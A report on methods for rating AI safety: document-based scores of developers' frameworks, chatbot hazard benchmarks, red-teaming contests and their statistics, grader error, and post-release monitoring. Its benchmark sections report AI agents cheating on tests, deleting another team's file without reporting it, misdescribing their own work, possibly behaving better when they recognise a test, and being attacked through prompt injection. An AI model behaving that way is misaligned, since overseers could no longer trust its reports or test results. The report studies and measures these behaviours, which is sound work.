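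Some of the highest scores went to lesser-known developers. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, got 90 percent for committing to yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also got 90 percent, for promising to re-test its models every three months or whenever their performance rises sixfold. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The researchers suggest one possible explanation: companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they write, so they can make ambitious promises more easily.

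G42's third place is weak evidence that it manages risk better than Meta or Microsoft, because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses in footnotes. A framework that SaferAI's staff helped draft would naturally contain what SaferAI scores, even if nobody favoured G42.

The table also leaves out six developers, including the French company Mistral, that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but did not. SaferAI scored only developers that had kept that promise, so Cohere appears in last place with 8 percent, while Mistral has no score.

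The scores are also getting old. SaferAI first released ratings on the 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic's 34 percent is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced on February 24, 2026 (Anthropic 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version drops the promise to pause even if competitors do not. The old score included partial credit for a commitment to pause, so it describes a framework that is no longer in force. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so readers should check a company's current score before relying on the one above.

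### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute relies more on expert judgement and less on a rubric. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, its staff gathered evidence on nine developers up to June 3 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent each company 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

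Seven outside specialists in AI research and governance then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They didn't score the indicators separately, and the institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer could give more weight to a company's treatment of whistleblowers than to its legal structure. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score.

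| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
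| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The evidence goes beyond companies' own documents. The current harms domain includes safety test results and reports of incidents, such as lawsuits over suicides. The existential safety domain covers plans for keeping control of future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in it.

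Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions of the Future of Life Institute's report, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. The cut-off for a C+ seems to be 2.3, though one passage of the summer report still describes 2.28 as a C+. xAI's score fell further, from 1.17 to 0.65, but part of that drop may reflect the company's decision not to answer the survey this time, because completing the survey is one of the ten indicators under information sharing.

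The change in Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks is more puzzling. It rose from C+ to B- after the company gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, even though one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers judged the new framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and noted its provisions for outside review, so the higher grade may be fair. But it shows that a company can weaken its most important promise and still improve its grade by adding detail to the rest of its framework.

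Because the reviewers decide what matters most, their outlook affects the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A developer could test its models carefully and still disagree with that policy. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether a C reflects general agreement or an average of Bs and Ds.

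Mistral objected to its grade on different grounds, telling Axios that the method penalises open models, which customers can download, modify and surround with their own safety controls. The complaint has some merit for indicators such as protection against fine-tuning (further training that can remove a model's safeguards), because a developer has little control over a model once others have downloaded it. But Mistral could have published a safety framework or answered the survey even though its models are open.

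The Future of Life Institute's grades are not fully independent of SaferAI's scores. In the safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence SaferAI had collected, although its own reviewers did the grading. Agreement between the two about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears. They do sometimes disagree, as when SaferAI places Meta one point above Google DeepMind and the institute places it well below.

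### Measuring disclosure alone

A rater can score how much a company discloses rather than judge how safe it is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) does this for 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. It uses 100 indicators: 34 on the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on how people use it. One indicator is whether the developer discloses its five largest sources of licensed training data, and another is whether it discloses how much energy it used for the final training run.

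The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies revealed least about. Many companies publish safety test results, but often without the details an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model. This matters for other ratings too, since a model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training data.

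These scores provide little direct evidence about safety. The indicator on risk thresholds, for example, covers only whether the company has disclosed them, so a company would get credit for disclosing a recklessly high threshold. IBM's 95 means that outsiders have more material for judging its models, though they might still judge the models harshly.

Even as a measure of openness, the index partly reflects how much effort companies put into it. Seven of them prepared their own reports for the researchers and tended to score considerably higher. The researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, using AI agents to help search and checking everything the agents found by hand. Similarly, the four companies that didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey took the bottom four places in its index. They may have had less to report, or lost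 marks because nobody told the institute about some of their practices.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers had rewritten the indicators, made several more demanding and added companies they had never scored before. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by half, which is probably too large a drop for the new indicators alone to explain.

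### When documents and practice differ

A document can mislead simply because the company does not do what it wrote. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. The same researchers gave xAI's framework 75 percent, the joint highest score, on the criterion about informing the public of risks. Both findings can be correct because the score rates only the framework's text. Someone who saw only the score would expect xAI to be among the companies most open about their models' risks.

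Grok 4 also shows how a company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it. A draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them.

Scores based on published documents can also be too low. A company may test its models thoroughly but write little about it, perhaps because its lawyers worry that detailed commitments could be used against it in court. It would then score below a company that does less but describes it better. When Google DeepMind revised its framework, it replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI lowered its score for internal advice and challenge, though the councils may have kept meeting as before. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges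 the same problem and adds that it can't judge, for example, how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

A survey helps a little, since Google DeepMind and Meta told the institute unpublished details about their whistleblowing policies. But the institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official statements are true.

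A company may also do what it says but do it badly. It could define a clear threshold for dangerous abilities but set it so high that a dangerous model passes, or hire an outside auditor who lacks the necessary skill. SaferAI's method would not detect either failure, because it assesses whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. The wording of its scale obscures this somewhat, since the full definition of 75 percent includes the phrase "implementation appears thorough", though the researchers have seen only a description of the implementation.

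The bank choosing a customer-service agent has another reason not to rely on SaferAI's scores, which concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and have little to do with mistaken refunds. Only someone with access to a developer's records and staff can find out whether it keeps its promises.

### Why score promises at all

The raters know about these problems and reasonably reply that a public commitment is worth scoring for its own sake, because other people can hold the company to it. Stelling and colleagues say they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. On this view, a developer that does good work in secret still deserves a low score, because regulators, customers and its own employees would have no public commitment to cite if it stopped. The institute's panel likewise wants outsiders to hold companies to their stated thresholds and red lines.

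The law has made this argument stronger. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, so it matters a great deal whether the company wrote "will" or "may". It remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

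Published commitments also help settle arguments about what is practical. If G42 promises a yearly external audit, a richer company will find it harder to claim that such audits are impossible. Published commitments also let outsiders see when a company weakens a specific promise. Four leading developers have retreated from earlier pledges to pause, and critics could identify this only because the pledges were in writing.

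The reply works best for firm, specific promises, and less well for marks earned by describing processes at length. Fines for broken promises also give a company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may", because even if $1 million is a small sum for a frontier developer, a court case is still a nuisance. Document scores counter this incentive by making vague wording embarrassing. A rater could strengthen that pressure by giving each developer one score for how much it has promised and another for how many of its promises it has kept, counting only those that outsiders can check. The first score would expose companies that promise little, and the second would have reflected the missing model card for Grok 4.

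## Scores from tests and red-teaming

A test-based score depends on what a system does, so a developer can't raise it by rewriting a policy. A rater produces the score by choosing scenarios, fixing the system's version and settings, running the tasks or attacks, deciding which outputs count as failures, and comparing the total with a reference. Any of these choices can change the score, sometimes by more than the gap between two competing models.

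### AILuminate, from hazard list to grade

MLCommons' AILuminate (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) tests general-purpose chatbots in twelve hazard categories: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice. A written standard defines what counts as a violation in each category. For example, a chatbot may explain how a type of fraud works but may not help someone commit it.

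Under the definitions, a reply to a medical, legal, financial or electoral question passes if it includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is right. A chatbot could recommend a disastrous investment and still pass if it suggested seeing a professional first.

Three outside suppliers wrote the prompts. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, with 1,000 per category in each set. Developers can practise on one set, and MLCommons keeps the other hidden for official grading, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for harmful help, and others imitate a user who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Every test consists of one message and one reply, so the prompts don't imitate an expert who studies each refusal and tries again.

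MLCommons also requires a developer that advertises a grade to offer the public the same model, safety filters and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message) as in the test.

A group of language models then judges each reply. MLCommons trained some of them on examples that were each labelled by a vote of three human annotators. It keeps the exact set of models secret, because a developer could otherwise build the same models into its product and block only the replies they would mark down.

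The score is the percentage of replies that the judges mark as violations. MLCommons turns this into a grade by dividing it by the score of a reference system. The reference is the model with the second-best score among those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by industry standards. The last column of the table shows what the grades would mean if the reference produced 240 violations in 12,000 replies, or 2 percent.

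| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

Only the top grade has a fixed meaning. The others depend on how a model compares with small open models. A model graded Good can produce almost 50% more violations than a small open model, and its grade can fall to Fair if the small models improve, even if its own behaviour doesn't change. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk.

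The overall grade can also hide a weakness concentrated in one hazard. With the same reference, a model that helped with 100 of the 1,000 weapons prompts and made no other mistakes would still be graded Very Good. AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard, and a careful buyer should read those first.

MLCommons lists the current version as Safety v1.0, with public results in English and French. Its introductory page, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, lists v1.1, so anyone comparing two grades should check that they come from the same version. A separate test measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. That test is still a draft (v0.5), and its report doesn't name the models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several frontier models earned Good or Very Good on the standard test, but every model did worse under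 jailbreak attempts.

A chatbot that refused every request would be useless but would still get an Excellent on AILuminate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tries to correct for this by measuring how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when common attack techniques are used.

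### Cheating rates in the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. One measures how often AI agents cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent cheats if it tampers with the program that scores its work, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

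The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. That makes at least 125 runs per model, and probably more, because rates such as 62.8 percent don't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 125. Gray Swan averages the results of the 25 scenarios to get each model's cheating rate. The table shows nine of the 20 models tested.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
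|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of neighbouring models is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with its results) is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be due to chance.

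These rates also don't predict how often an agent will cheat at work, because the scenarios presumably all offer some way to cheat and many real tasks don't. Different scenarios can produce different rates and gaps between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tentatively reports cheating rates of about 10 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 on another benchmark, though the two models tie in Gray Swan's table. Part of the difference may come from Fable 5.2 behaving better when it recognises a test.

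### What zero failures can show

Suppose the bank's engineers send a vendor's agent 5,000 test messages, and it never reveals another customer's balance. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. To find how far above, they can ask what failure rate p would give only a 5 percent chance of such a clean result:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

If an agent reveals no account balances in 5,000 test messages, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.06 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this bound. If the true rate were that high, an agent that handled a million messages would reveal about 600 balances. With no failures in only 500 messages, the bound is 0.6 percent.

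A failure rate based on only a few failures is also very uncertain. With three failures in 500 messages, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.7 percent, so a second vendor's agent that failed five times might well be safer.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the messages customers will send, but trials often aren't independent. If the engineers made their 5,000 messages by putting fifty different names into each of 100 templates, the agent may respond to a template in the same way whatever the name. They would then effectively have 100 trials, and the upper bound would be about 3 percent, fifty times higher. Ghosh and colleagues list this kind of padding among the ways a benchmark can mislead, and they recommend reporting the number of original prompts and templates.

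Repeated runs of one scenario raise the same problem. Suppose a scenario includes an unprotected file with the answers in it. A model inclined to look at such files may do so in all five runs, and a model that isn't may never do so. The second run then adds little to what the first one showed. With 25 scenarios run five times each, and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of independent runs is

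125 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 42

Running each scenario a thousand times would raise this only to about 50. To learn much more, a rater needs new scenarios.

Correlation also affects what a score means to a buyer. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, as would a model that cheated in one run in 25 regardless of the scenario. A company could avoid the first model's weakness by not using it for one type of task, but the second might cheat on any task. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment as well as the average, which helps buyers distinguish the two.

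### How many tries an attacker gets

Attackers who keep trying are more likely to succeed. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 percent. A rater therefore has to fix the attack budget, meaning how many attempts, how much time or how much money the attacker gets, and publish it with the score.

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan ran an open competition with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Contestants tried to make AI agents misbehave in 44 specific ways, such as revealing confidential information or using a tool for something forbidden. They made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the mode that reasons before answering,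 at 1.47 percent of conversations, and most often against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, at 6.49 percent.

Contestants got every model to misbehave in all 44 ways, although those figures make the models look fairly robust. The five leaders each finished with exactly 924 distinct successes, which is 44 times 21, so each had apparently got all 44 kinds of misbehavior from all but one of the models.

The next table shows how the comparison between the best and worst models would change with the budget if attempts were independent.

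| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking) | 14% | 77% |
| 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 49% | 99.9% |

A single attempt is more than four times as likely to break the weaker model. Over 100 attempts, attackers would probably break both. The bank should use the column that best matches the number of attempts an attacker could make. If its agent locks an account after three suspicious messages, the single-attempt rate may be a fair guide, unless criminals can open new accounts cheaply.

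Real attempts aren't independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate the risk. A 1 percent success rate might mean that the model always complies with 1 percent of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, in which case repeating a refused request gains nothing. But attackers can also learn from earlier attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. Ghosh and colleagues report preliminary work by the company PRISM Eval in which a program rewrote its attacks according to the model's replies. The attacks' effectiveness rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds, whereas five independent tries at 8 percent would have had a 34 percent chance of at least one success. The techniques that worked best also differed between models, so a fixed list of attacks may favour a model that is weak against attacks not on the list.

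Contest results are also hard to compare because contestants choose which models to attack and get better with practice. OpenAI's o3 model joined towards the end of the 2025 challenge and faced 13,958 attempts, compared with 110,089 for the top-ranked model. Its score of 2.50 percent may reflect more experienced attackers as well as its own defences.

In the 2025 challenge, an attempt was a whole conversation, but Gray Swan's contests now count each user message as an attempt. In the November 2026 contest, success rates ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Because one conversation may contain many messages, comparing these rates directly with the 2025 rates doesn't show whether models have improved.

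Another approach is to measure the cost of breaking a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A dollar figure is easier than a percentage to compare with what real criminals could spend, although it will fall once somebody publishes a working method.

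### Mistakes by the grader

Graders, which can be people or programs, decide which outputs count as failures, and they make mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a grader catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes.

Suppose a grader with 90 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity marks 3 percent of an agent's outputs as failures. The true rate is

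(0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 1.1%

Of 10,000 outputs, about 114 are real failures, and the grader catches 102 of them. It also wrongly marks 2 percent of the other 9,886 as failures. This adds 198 false alarms, so about two thirds of the 300 recorded failures are wrong. Because real failures are rare, even a 2 percent error rate on good outputs produces more false alarms than correct detections.

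The correction is only as reliable as the estimate of the grader's accuracy. If specificity were 97.5 percent instead of 98, the true failure rate would be 0.6 percent. At 98.5 percent, it would be 1.7 percent, nearly three times as high. A rater needs thousands of human-checked outputs to measure specificity precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

MLCommons designed its AILuminate judges to miss as few violations as possible, even if that meant many false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty they observed, and they acknowledge that a model's error band can span several grades. Dividing one inflated score by another doesn't remove the inflation, although they argue that the grades are largely protected because false alarms affect the reference system too. Suppose the reference truly violates the standard in 2 percent of replies and a new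 model in 0.5 percent. The new model's rate is a quarter of the reference's, so it should get a Very Good. With the grader from the example above, the measured rates would be 3.76 and 2.44 percent, a ratio of 0.65, and the model would get a Good. False alarms push all the ratios towards 1, so they hide differences between models. If the judges wrongly mark more than one reply in a thousand as a violation, even a flawless model can't get an Excellent.

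Judging agents is harder, because the grader must follow a long series of actions as well as check a final answer. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, testers from eight countries and the European Commission compared language-model judges with human annotators. The agents' tasks involved fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. The two judge models disagreed with the humans about 23 and 28 percent of the time. For most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans, because they missed subtle problems and inconsistencies. If an agent actually passed 40 percent of its tasks and a judge wrongly passed it on another 23 percent, its score would be 63 percent.

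Human checks can also be wrong. When peralice skimmed the few runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 had supposedly cheated, the automated graders seemed to have made mistakes. A closer look showed that the graders were right and that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on either kind of judge by planting known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The resulting count is much more reliable, but it covers only the loopholes that someone thought to plant.

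Gray Swan's 2025 challenge combined automated judging with appeals, which UK AISI staff reviewed by hand. Appeals probably corrected missed successes more often than undeserved ones, since contestants had no reason to dispute a result in their favor.

### Repeating a test in another laboratory

If a score is a property of the model, another laboratory should be able to reproduce it, and the joint exercise also examined what this requires. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. They first agreed on common settings: ten attempts per task, at most 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Each laboratory then changed different settings to see the effect.

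Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and modest changes to the agents' instructions or tools also made little difference. Raising the temperature lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's, so testing both at a high temperature would have made the first look less capable than it was. The number of attempts also mattered. UK AISI therefore recommends trying out settings on a few tasks before the full test and adjusting them for each model.

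A rater can test every model with identical settings or adjust the settings for each model. Identical settings are simple and look fair, but they may suit one model better than another. Adjusted settings show what each model can do at its best, which is what matters for dangerous abilities, but they give the rater more discretion. For a product rating, the settings that customers use seem best.

Faulty test environments were a larger problem than most of the settings. The agents ran into software bugs on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the bugs don't explain every failure, but they may have lowered the scores. A low score on a test of hacking ability is reassuring, but a broken environment can also produce one, so someone has to read the transcripts to find out whether it did.

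The exercise covered only two models and had limited statistical power, so it can't show how closely laboratories agree in general. Its participants used a statistical method that treats runs of the same task as related, so repeated runs don't count as independent evidence. Another laboratory can repeat a test only if the rater publishes the settings. Gray Swan and MLCommons both keep their official test questions private, so outsiders can check their methods more easily than their results.

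### From a model's score to a product

Under AILuminate's rules, a model's grade applies narrowly. A company that adds a new system prompt to a tested model must present the result as untested. The bank's vendor has added such a prompt and has also connected the model to account records and a refund system.

AI models seem to score much lower on safety when they have access to tools. In the joint exercise, the better of the two agents behaved safely in about 57 percent of tasks in its best language, and the other in about 35 percent. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, pass rates had reached about 99 percent. The models and topics were different, so the comparison is rough, but a high score for safe conversation does not guarantee safe action.

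Tests of different agent weaknesses can also rank models differently. Google's newest Gemini models score worse than OpenAI's on cheating, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. For a bank whose agent opens attachments from strangers, the prompt injection ranking may matter more.

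A product can also be safer than its model. If the vendor's payment software refuses any refund above $200 without human approval, an attacker who completely fools the model still can't get $5,000 in one payment. Filters also help. Ghosh and colleagues tested some models through developers' online services, which can include extra safeguards. They advise companies that download an open model to install the safety filters that come with it.

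The bank can use model scores to narrow the choice of vendors, but it should then test each agent as it will run, with the same instructions, permissions and limits. Some certification schemes, including AIUC-1, also test the finished product. If the agent handles about 300 varied messages without a failure, the bank can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on messages of that kind is below 1 percent. A test of this size is practical for finding ordinary mistakes, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a skilled attacker. To test that, the bank would need red-teamers with a realistic budget. If the vendor changes the agent's model or permissions, the bank has to repeat the tests.

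## Monitoring after release, compared with cyber-security scores

A rating describes a system as it was when somebody examined it. If a bank buys a customer-service agent in January because of its good grade, the bank may be running a quite different system by June, even though the product's name and grade haven't changed.

The vendor may have changed the agent's model, instructions or tools, and attackers may have found new methods. The bank may also start using the agent for new tasks, such as mortgage applications, that the rater never tested.

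A fixed expiry date is a crude solution. Suppose that changes important enough to need a new test come at random, once every two months on average. The chance that a result still describes the current agent is then 61 percent after one month, 22 percent after three months and about 0.25 percent after a year. A one-year certificate would, on average, be accurate for only its first two months.

### Three speeds of review

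Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a developer's work about as often as it changes. Auditors would examine areas that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review of whether safeguards were in place and the company had made sensible decisions. Automated checks would run continuously on the fastest-changing parts, such as a model's answers, its settings and the ways people use it.

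Automated checks can detect changes quickly, but they also raise false alarms. Suppose a rater sends the bank's agent 50 varied messages every night and raises an alarm after any failure. If an unannounced update increases the agent's failure rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, the rater has about a 40 percent chance of noticing on a given night and a 95 percent chance within six nights. But even without the update, the rater would get an alarm about once every three weeks, so it should investigate an alarm before lowering the grade. If the rater relied only on the quarterly retests that AIUC-1 requires, the update would go unnoticed for about six weeks on average.

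Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, so that it lapses or drops to a lower status when one of them no longer holds. For example, an auditor might conclude on March 1 that the bank's agent reveals another customer's balance in response to fewer than 1 percent of ordinary messages. The published finding would name the model version, the agent's instructions and its permissions, including a $200 limit on refunds. It would expire on September 1, or earlier if the vendor changed the model or raised the limit. A confirmed leak would suspend the finding until the auditor found the cause. Adding new opening hours to the agent's instructions would not affect the finding.

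Deciding which changes matter is harder in less obvious cases. Aviation has a similar rule: an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if a change means that it no longer meets the requirements. But AI systems change more often, sometimes in subtle ways, and Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should require a new review. The paper asks companies to warn auditors of changes in advance, but a rater working without the company's help has to detect them itself.

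### What outsiders can watch

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public endpoints, the interfaces through which anyone can send requests to a model | Changes in a model's answers to a fixed set of tests | Problems in products that other companies build on the model |
| Version notices | New models, retired models and announced changes | Changes nobody announced |
| Incident databases, compiled largely from news reports | Failures that became public | Failures that victims didn't notice or report |
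| Company disclosures | Incidents and test results that the company chose or had to publish | Anything the company left out |
| Court cases | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Recent events, and disputes settled in private |

The developer also has usage logs, which can show how many people have tried a new attack and how often it worked. It knows about incidents its staff caught before anyone outside noticed. The developer has good reason not to publish the logs, since they contain customers' private messages, but without them outsiders can't turn a count of incidents into a rate.

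### How cyber-security scores work

Companies that rate other organisations' cyber-security have worked with similar limits for more than a decade. Bitsight, for example, rates hundreds of thousands of organisations, and SecurityScorecard rates more than 12 million. Insurers use the ratings to price policies, and companies use them to check suppliers.

Neither rater breaks into anyone's network. Bitsight (2026) says it sends harmless queries to internet-connected computers to look for weaknesses, such as outdated software, badly configured encryption and open ports (points where a computer accepts connections). It also looks for signs that criminals already control a machine, such as the machine sending spam or searching for other computers to infect.

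These observations come with an internet address, and the rater has to work out which company it belongs to. The rater uses registration records, domain names and other clues, but cloud providers can reassign an address within hours. In *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology*, SecurityScorecard's account of its own method, Sohval (2024) describes this attribution as probabilistic. The document gives two different figures for how often SecurityScorecard assigns a domain to the wrong organisation: under 5 percent and under 1 percent. At 5 percent, a company with 200 listed domains could lose marks for ten that belong to others.

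The rater then adjusts for size, because a company with 100,000 computers will have more problems than one with ten. SecurityScorecard compares each company's number of problems with the average for companies of similar size. It doesn't divide by the number of computers, because problems don't increase in proportion to size. SecurityScorecard then gives more weight to problems that are more closely correlated with breaches, adds up the results and converts the total into a grade from A to F.

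Bitsight ranks each company against all the others on 26 types of evidence and combines the ranks into a score that currently runs from 300 to 820. Since July 2026, signs of infected machines have counted for 26 percent of the score and the handling of critical software vulnerabilities for 20 percent, according to Al Rashid, Hadjinicolaou and Yang (2026), in *Bitsight's Ratings Algorithm Update for 2026 Makes Risk Vectors More Impactful*.

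Both companies also have rules for when old evidence expires. If Bitsight can confirm that a company has closed an open port, it usually updates the score immediately. Otherwise the finding counts for 60 days. An infection counts most on the day it happens and then gradually less, because Bitsight's data suggest that a single infection signals weak security for several months. SecurityScorecard cuts a company's score by 10 percent when a breach becomes public, but the penalty disappears within 30 days. It checks its paying customers and the suppliers they follow daily for many problems, but checks other companies only about weekly, so scores for the first group can be more current.

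### Whether the scores predict breaches

An early test, *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015), used the same kind of evidence but neither company's scores. The researchers collected 258 facts about each organisation's network, such as the share of its security certificates that browsers wouldn't trust and how many of its addresses appeared on spam blacklists each day. They matched them to more than 1,000 reported incidents from 2013 and 2014, then trained a statistical model on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones, using only evidence from before each incident. The model flagged 90 percent of the organisations that had incidents and 10 percent of those that didn't.

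Because incidents are rare, a model with those error rates would flag mostly suppliers that have no incident. If 2.35 percent of 10,000 suppliers had an incident in a year, the model would flag about 212 of those 235, along with 977 that had none. A bank that rejected every flagged supplier would turn away more than four harmless ones for each one that had an incident. An insurer could still use the flags to set prices, because about 18 percent of flagged suppliers would have incidents, compared with about 0.3 percent of the others.

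The accuracy may also be somewhat inflated. Liu and colleagues chose the organisations without incidents at random from millions of network owners, many of them presumably obscure, whereas the victims were prominent enough for someone to report their incidents. The model may partly have learned to recognise prominent organisations. But some of its apparent false alarms may have been real incidents that nobody reported. Two of the researchers worked for QuadMetrics, a cyber-risk company, and the paper suggests commercial uses for the method.

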